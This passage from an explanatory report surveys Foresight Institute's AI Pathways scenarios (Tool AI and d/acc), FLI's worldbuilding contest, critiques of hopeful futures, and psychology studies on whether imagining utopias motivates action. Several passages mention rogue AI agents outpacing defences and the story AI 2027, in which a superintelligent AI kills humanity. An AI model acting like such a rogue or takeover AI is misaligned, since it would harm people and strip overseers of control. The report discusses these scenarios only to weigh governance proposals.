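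Buterin and Aguirre each advised on a future they already favoured. This probably made the scenarios more detailed, but someone who thought the ideas were hopeless would be better at finding their flaws. Foresight asked Aguirre to stress-test the Tool AI scenario in a podcast, though, including its incentives, its liability rules and whether anyone could make it happen.

Foresight also worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in both futures. It offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments, not the most accurate forecasts, which makes sense because the questions may take years to resolve. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the competition ended in November 2025, but forecasting stays open until 2030. The questions are also the part of the project most likely to prove it wrong. If forecasters give the early milestones little chance, or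 the dates pass without them, readers will know that the path to that future has a problem, even if they still like that future.

### Tool AI

Tool AI is powerful, controllable AI with limited agency. It assists human judgment rather than replacing it. In this scenario, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by building better tools, often narrow ones, instead of systems that act on their own.

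The idea is older than the project. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools with agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Aguirre has since sorted AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is extremely capable but narrow and easy to control. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but not general or very capable. Aguirre thinks that combining two of these properties calls for major efforts to manage the risk, and that people should not build systems that fully combine all three.

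Foresight draws the line less sharply, describing tools built without "too much general or agentic intelligence", which leaves some cases hard to classify. A coding assistant that suggests one line is clearly a tool. One that writes a whole program, tests it and fixes its own mistakes before showing anyone is still assisting a person, but it has made hundreds of decisions. A law based on Tool AI would need to settle how many of those decisions a person has to approve.

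Human approval also takes time, and the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) discusses the trade-off between safety and speed. Suppose a laboratory needs 30 rounds of design and testing to find a promising drug, and human review adds a day to each round. Tool AI would then take a month longer than an agent that didn't wait for review. Drug development takes years, so a month's delay may be worth accepting to catch a dangerous mistake. But a company defending its computers against an automated attack can't wait a day for each decision. Tool AI is therefore easier to imagine in medicine and science than in work where fast reactions matter most.

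In daily life, the main difference would be who makes the final decision. A doctor using Tool AI might get a diagnosis, the evidence for it and three possible treatments, then choose one with the patient. But if the AI is nearly always right and the doctor has 40 patients to see, the doctor may start approving everything it suggests. The doctor would then be in charge only formally, so the scenario depends on workplaces giving people enough time to disagree with the AI.

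The political condition is harder to meet. Companies would have to hold back from building agents even when agents were cheaper than people with tools. Aguirre's proposals in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* include legal liability, limits on access, outside guardrails and international cooperation. If developers were liable for the harm an autonomous system caused, insurers would charge more to cover it, and a tool that left decisions to people could become the cheaper product. Liability works for accidents a company can afford, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

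### d/acc

Buterin introduced d/acc in late 2023 in *My techno-optimism*. According to *d/acc*, a dialogue in the newsletter *Technological Metamodernism*, it was a response to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. Buterin agrees that delaying technology is very harmful, but thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unique care. In Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive.

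"Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. "Defensive" technologies help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. Examples include vaccines and software that finds security holes so that its users can fix them. In a decentralized system, no single company or government can control everything, and the failure of one doesn't bring down the whole system. In a democratic system, the people affected have a say.

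In the d/acc scenario, much of the progress comes from coordination technologies, which help large numbers of people make decisions and work together without a central manager. The prediction markets in Cities of Orare, a world from Foresight's first course, are an example. People also build systems that can survive attacks and infrastructure that protects privacy. For instance, hospitals could train a shared medical model without handing their patients' records to one company. Patients would benefit from what other hospitals had learned, and a thief who broke into one hospital's records wouldn't get the others'.

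Besides technology, this future needs someone to pay for defences that benefit people who never contributed, and it needs local groups to use compatible systems. If each of 1,000 towns chose its own way to share medical data, the towns would find it hard to work together. They would need common standards, and whoever wrote those standards would have some of the central power that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

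The four goals can also conflict. A model that designs vaccines might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Publishing the model would spread power, but keeping it private might be the better defence. Buterin's term, d/acc, doesn't rank the goals, so its supporters can disagree about what to do with the same model.

Buterin sees building a broad coalition as part of the work. At a "d/acc day" event, people from different fields seemed to enjoy learning about one another's work, and Buterin thinks this alone shows the value of the idea. The event does show that the idea can bring people together, which a decentralized movement needs, but it is little evidence that defence will keep up with attack.

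### How the two pathways compare

In the Tool AI scenario, people keep control by limiting what AI can do on its own. In the d/acc scenario, they spread control among many groups. Tool AI could still leave one company owning every important tool, and d/acc could still leave many communities running agents they didn't fully understand. It might therefore make sense to combine the pathways into a future of limited tools with many owners. Erkers discussed combining them on FLI's podcast.

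**What stops someone from building uncontrolled agents?** Good tools make agents less necessary, but a Tool AI world would also need rules and a way to catch people who broke them. A d/acc world would rely more on limiting the damage. If most software were secure and most cities could detect a new disease early, a rogue agent would have fewer ways to cause harm. But defenders have to prepare for many kinds of attack, and a capable agent might find one they missed. A society also has more places to watch when the means of building AI are spread more widely.

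The claim that tools can deliver most of AGI's benefits is important to the politics as well as the economics, because it affects how much a country would gain by breaking an agreement to build only tools. Suppose an economy would gain 100 units a year from autonomous agents, and tools could provide 95 of them. A country that broke the agreement would gain 5 more units and take on the risk of losing control. If tools provided only 40 units, it would gain 60 more, and its rivals would worry that it was about to break the agreement.

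Participants at the 2024 hackathon had already identified this problem. They described the current incentives as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each country does better by acting alone even though all would do better by cooperating. They wanted rewards for countries that comply and penalties for those that don't.

Under d/acc, countries could strengthen their own defences without waiting for everyone else to agree, so one defector wouldn't end the project. But a government that put most of its computing power into a single military system might still overwhelm neighbours that had spread theirs out.

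Foresight answers only the question of control in its summaries of the scenarios, and only in outline. It doesn't say how to enforce limits on agents or how to respond to a country that breaks them. Both matter more for Tool AI, because one powerful agent could undo everyone else's restraint.

### Hyper-entities

Petrini and Erkers have also collected what they call "hyper-entities". *Hyper-Entities* defines a hyper-entity as a system that doesn't exist yet but already affects how people cooperate, where they invest and what stories they tell. The scientist Michael Nielsen, who spoke at Existential Hope Day, discussed the idea in the Existential Hope Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen on Hyper-entities, Tools for Thought, and Wise Optimism* (2025). The episode's examples are the Internet before the 1990s and AGI now. Companies are already raising money to build AGI, and governments are already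 planning for it.

Petrini and Erkers chose 39 hyper-entities from more than 300 candidates drawn from Foresight's podcasts, essays and World Gallery submissions. On a separate page, Foresight describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to score hyper-entities from 109 sources. Claude gives each one up to 5 points for each of the four meanings of d/acc. A high score means that an imagined system fits Buterin's values, not that anyone can build it. The scores also depend heavily on how a system is described. If a supporter describes a future network as open, secure and run by its users, that description alone meets most of the criteria.

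## Are these futures plausible, and do they influence anyone?

The case for Existential Hope is that most familiar images of the future, especially a future with AI, are dystopian, while people tend to work towards what they can picture and believe possible. Detailed, hopeful images should therefore help them make better choices about AI. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Guillaume Riesen raised the point about what motivates people with Mako Yass, the winner of the institute's contest, and Yass agreed.

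When the Future of Life Institute announced the contest, it also argued that a vivid image of catastrophe can make people oppose a technology outright, however unlikely the catastrophe is. It said that telling these people researchers can reduce the risk doesn't give them a reason to accept any risk at all, but a believable picture of the benefits might.

### Are hopeful futures scarce?

The evidence that hopeful visions of the future are scarce is mostly people's impressions. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* reports that Anna Yelizarova, who managed FLI's contest, felt bombarded by images of dystopia. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Peter Diamandis, founder of the prize organization XPRIZE, was tired of doomsday films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Both were promoting contests for hopeful futures, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

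Google backed Diamandis's contest, the Future Vision XPRIZE, which had a fund of $3.5 million. Entrants made three-minute trailers or short films about a hopeful future with technology. The winner would get $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million to develop a feature film, according to XPRIZE (2026). The judges included the novelist Neal Stephenson. Google announced in September that the trailer *The Gifted* had won (*The Gifted wins Future Vision XPRIZE*, 2026). The film development money alone was 250 times the $10,000 total that Foresight offered in its 2026 AI Futures Challenge.

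That year, the Protopian Prize's *The Fiction Contest* invited stories about futures that are "workably better than today", in which people meet obstacles and make gradual progress. Kevin Kelly, who coined "protopian", was a judge. One of the awards was a Public AI Prize.

This much money and attention strongly suggests that at least some people want hopeful futures. But a trailer can show a pleasant city without explaining who paid for it, so the XPRIZE may not produce many of the detailed paths that Foresight wants. The Protopian Prize comes closer to producing them. Yass named *Terra Ignota*, a series of novels by Ada Palmer, as a hopeful influence, but called it one of the few. Palmer later taught storytelling in Foresight's course.

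In a comment on FLI's announcement, a forum reader called Czynski disputed the claim that imagined good futures with AGI are scarce. Czynski argued that people already put plenty of effort into imagining them, and that FLI just didn't like the results, which were either bad utopias or good ones that frighten people. Czynski cited "Eutopia is Scary", an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that a truly better future would shock us as much as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin. By that argument, an imagined future that looks familiar is probably false.

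Jackson Wagner, who later became a finalist, replied that 2045 could be an early stage in a transition to something stranger, and that people who had learned to control a superintelligent AI might ask it to go slowly so that they could adjust. Wagner also thought an honest description of a strange but good future should still make it sound good.

### What the premises leave out

FLI's rules excluded catastrophe, so entrants could not answer that people had failed to keep AGI safe, even if they thought failure was the most likely result.

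The forum user kokotajlod accepted that the futures should be good, but worried that entrants would be "playing on easy mode". A good outcome depends partly on facts nobody can change, such as how hard it is to make an AI share human goals. Writers who need a happy ending will tend to assume those facts are favourable.

To show the danger, kokotajlod imagined asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The writers would make the virus less infectious, the masks more effective and the public more obedient. A government that based its plans on these stories might order lockdowns harsh enough to damage the economy but too weak to control the virus.

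Suppose, similarly, that humanity has a 30 percent chance of a good future with AGI, made up of a 20 percent chance of one where safety turns out to be easy and a 10 percent chance of one where it is hard but people manage it. Most writers will choose an easy world because it needs less explanation. Their plans would then be useless in the hard worlds, where people would need a plan most.

FLI answered that worldbuilding "is not prediction", so an entry could be improbable as long as it was plausible. Wagner compared the entries to the business plan of an ambitious start-up, which might begin with a private rocket and end with a colony on Mars. Such a plan is unlikely to succeed, but it gives people something to aim for. This is a good reply to someone who says a world is improbable, but it doesn't answer kokotajlod, who objected only to lucky circumstances and not to difficult plans. One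 of FLI's organizers agreed that success through people's actions was more interesting than success through luck, and said the team would consider changing the rules to emphasize this.

Other readers thought the rules contradicted themselves, because they required AGI to have existed for five years, and these readers expected it to transform the world beyond recognition much sooner. One commenter replied using a definition of gradual AI progress in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of about 9 percent a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through, and "AGI" means the AI that exists at that point, the remaining four years plus the two-year doubling give the world about six years before the most extreme changes. So the rules can be consistent, but only for someone who expects gradual progress and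 is willing to use the word "AGI" that early.

The finalists' entries partly confirmed the worry about easy mode. Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of them were about large companies and the climate, but thought many entrants were too optimistic about AI safety because they didn't realize how difficult the problem was. Wagner also admitted to making things easy by having governments adopt prediction markets and other reforms effortlessly.

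The frankest criticism came from Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. He led the team behind *Hall of Mirrors*, one of the third-place worlds. In that world, limited AI systems do most office work and people live in separate media bubbles, while DeepMind keeps the only AGI, called Siren, in strict quarantine. Wagner had picked *Hall of Mirrors* as a favourite and praised its realism about human motives and institutions.

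Vassar was less convinced. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it well enough to have a real chance of survival. He expected humanity to survive because he thought AGI would take longer. That is less reassuring now, because AI systems were already doing important original mathematics in 2026, while in his story only Siren can do it in 2045.

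Vassar also gave his imagined society a more than 70 percent chance, perhaps more than 80, of collapsing well before 2045. He relied on some good luck but tried to avoid any assumption with less than about a 10 percent chance of holding. But if a world depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance that all three hold is less than 3 percent.

AI Pathways, Foresight's pair of scenarios, has drawn much less criticism on the same forum. FLI's announcement drew 55 comments, including the organizers' replies. The launch post for AI Pathways drew one, in which its organizers linked to a podcast.

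### Tool AI and the agents of 2026

Developments since the launch are a harder test of AI Pathways. In its Tool AI scenario, published in August 2025, developers limit how far AI can act on its own, but by 2026 leading companies were deploying AI agents in large teams.

A team of agents can still have some features of Tool AI, because a person can set its task and check the result. But one person can't realistically approve every step a large team takes, and the scenario depends on limiting how much agents do without approval.

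The scenario therefore fails, at least for now, as a forecast that companies would hold back. But the Foresight Institute claimed only that it is "plausible given specific conditions". Those conditions include strong reasons for developers not to build agents, and the agents of 2026 show that the reasons so far have been too weak. They don't rule out that tools could deliver most of AGI's benefits, or that liability laws and international agreements could change what companies build.

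AI agents already in use make a Tool AI future harder to reach. In 2026, a government that wanted that future would have to persuade companies to give up products they were already using, as well as ones they hoped to build. Foresight's 2025 course has the same difficulty because its participants start from a 2035 in which AI is still a tool. The d/acc scenario is less affected because it doesn't depend on everyone limiting their agents.

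### Does imagining a good future motivate people?

Psychologists have tested whether imagining a good future influences people, though with ideal societies, climate change and personal goals instead of AI. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 201 Americans, some of whom wrote about their ideal society. These participants then averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale of willingness to work for social change, compared with 4.34 for a control group that wrote nothing. They were also less satisfied with their own society than the control group was, but no more inclined to escape into daydreams.

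In another experiment, with 197 people, participants became more willing to act if they described only their ideal society, or described it before their present one. Those who described the present and then the ideal were no more willing than the control groups.

This may matter for Foresight's worksheet, which describes a troubled 2035 before participants imagine a better one. The comparison is inexact because the troubled society is imaginary and participants criticize their own plans after describing their vision. But Foresight could easily try the opposite order.

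Research on personal goals points the other way. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) asked 164 female students to imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half kept imagining how good they looked and how much everyone admired them. The others questioned the fantasy, and some wrote about blisters and tripping. Systolic blood pressure, which the researchers used as a sign of energy, fell by about 1.7 points in the first group and barely changed in the second.

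The effect was small, and fantasizing about shoes is very different from imagining the future of humanity. Still, three more experiments linked positive fantasies to lower energy. In Oettingen's earlier research outside the laboratory, students who had more positive fantasies about someone they liked were less likely to start a relationship with that person over the next five months. Kappes and Oettingen's explanation is that people who enjoy success in their imagination feel less need to work for it.

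The two lines of research may be compatible. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, thinking about obstacles after imagining success can turn a fantasy into a goal, as long as people expect to succeed. If they don't, they tend to postpone the goal or give it up. Fernando and colleagues suspected that people who imagine a utopia compare it with their own society unprompted. If so, the worksheet's questions about obstacles and crises may motivate participants more than its hopeful vision statement does. They could also discourage participants who decide the obstacles are too great.

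The kind of utopia matters too. *Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, compared an ecological city that had just enough for everyone with a high-technology city that had robots and abundant wealth. In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither city raised the average motivation to change society. Among people given the green city, those who liked it more were more motivated and more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. There was no such link among people given the high-technology city.

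A second experiment, with 288 people, suggested that this was because participants saw more ways for ordinary citizens to help bring about the green city. The experiment's measures of action were mostly environmental, which favoured the green city, but the result is still awkward for a program whose futures often depend on advanced technology. Most people can't build a safe AI system, but they could take part in a citizens' panel or trade in a local prediction market, so worlds that give the public a role may motivate more people than worlds where experts solve everything.

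Hope can also have a downside. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, asked people to imagine that the world either had or had not dealt with climate change. In the first study, with 413 people, the hopeful group averaged 4.01 on a seven-point scale of intention to take climate action, compared with 3.63 for people who imagined nothing.

The second study had about 440 people, and Daysh and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance. The hopeful task raised hope but lowered fear, and these effects cancelled out, so intentions to act did not rise overall. Intentions averaged 3.62 in the hopeful group and 3.96 in the group that imagined a bad future. Fear was more closely linked to intentions than hope was. If people respond the same way to scenarios about AI, a hopeful one could make some of them less likely to act by calming them.

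Most people who come across Foresight's scenarios will read one rather than build one. There is some encouraging evidence for readers too. *From imagination to activism* cites research in which reading about a positive ecological society motivated people to take environmental action. But these studies mostly measured intentions soon after a short task, so they can't show whether someone who takes a course on AI futures acts differently a year later.

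### Reach and effect

It is unclear how many people have enrolled in or finished Foresight's 2025 course. Zencastr, which hosts FLI's podcast, has shown only 78 plays for the episode on Yass's winning world and 31 for the one on *Hall of Mirrors*, though both counts probably leave out people who listened elsewhere. Even a large audience would show only that people had come across the ideas, not that the program had led anyone to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

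The best evidence of influence comes from the organizers. FLI credited its 2019 summit with starting several of its policy initiatives, but didn't name them in the contest announcement. Entrants' accounts are mixed. Rebecca Rapple, a finalist, found the work uplifting and described such a world as "a future that I want to fight for". Vassar enjoyed the project and said it made some of his ideas more concrete, but it hardly changed his basic view of where the world was heading. Yass entered mainly because other people had called the rules impossible. People who enter a contest like this are already interested in the future, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how these futures affect everyone else.

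Alarming scenarios have a clearer record of influencing people. The journalist Pearl (2026) lists three in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. The US vice president says he read *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity. A story by Citrini Research about mass unemployment among office workers caused stocks to dip. Members of the European Parliament read *Europe 2031*, about a continent that falls behind in AI.

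Pearl thinks this influence is harmful because authors choose an ending and work backwards, and even when they are open about this, "readers will still think you're predicting the future". Pearl was not writing about Foresight, but backcasting also starts from a chosen ending, and Foresight relies on the kind of disclaimer that Pearl thinks readers ignore. Hopeful details can mislead people too. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson reportedly regretted making cryptocurrency part of a climate solution in *The Ministry for the Future*.

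Pearl grants that a story can "clear away mental fog" when people already talk about a situation without thinking much about how it could come about. Foresight's reason for writing about Tool AI and d/acc is similar. The three alarming scenarios also show that a written story about AI can reach people in power. But Pearl believes writing is especially good at scaring people and that frightening ideas stick, so Foresight can't assume a hopeful story would spread as widely.
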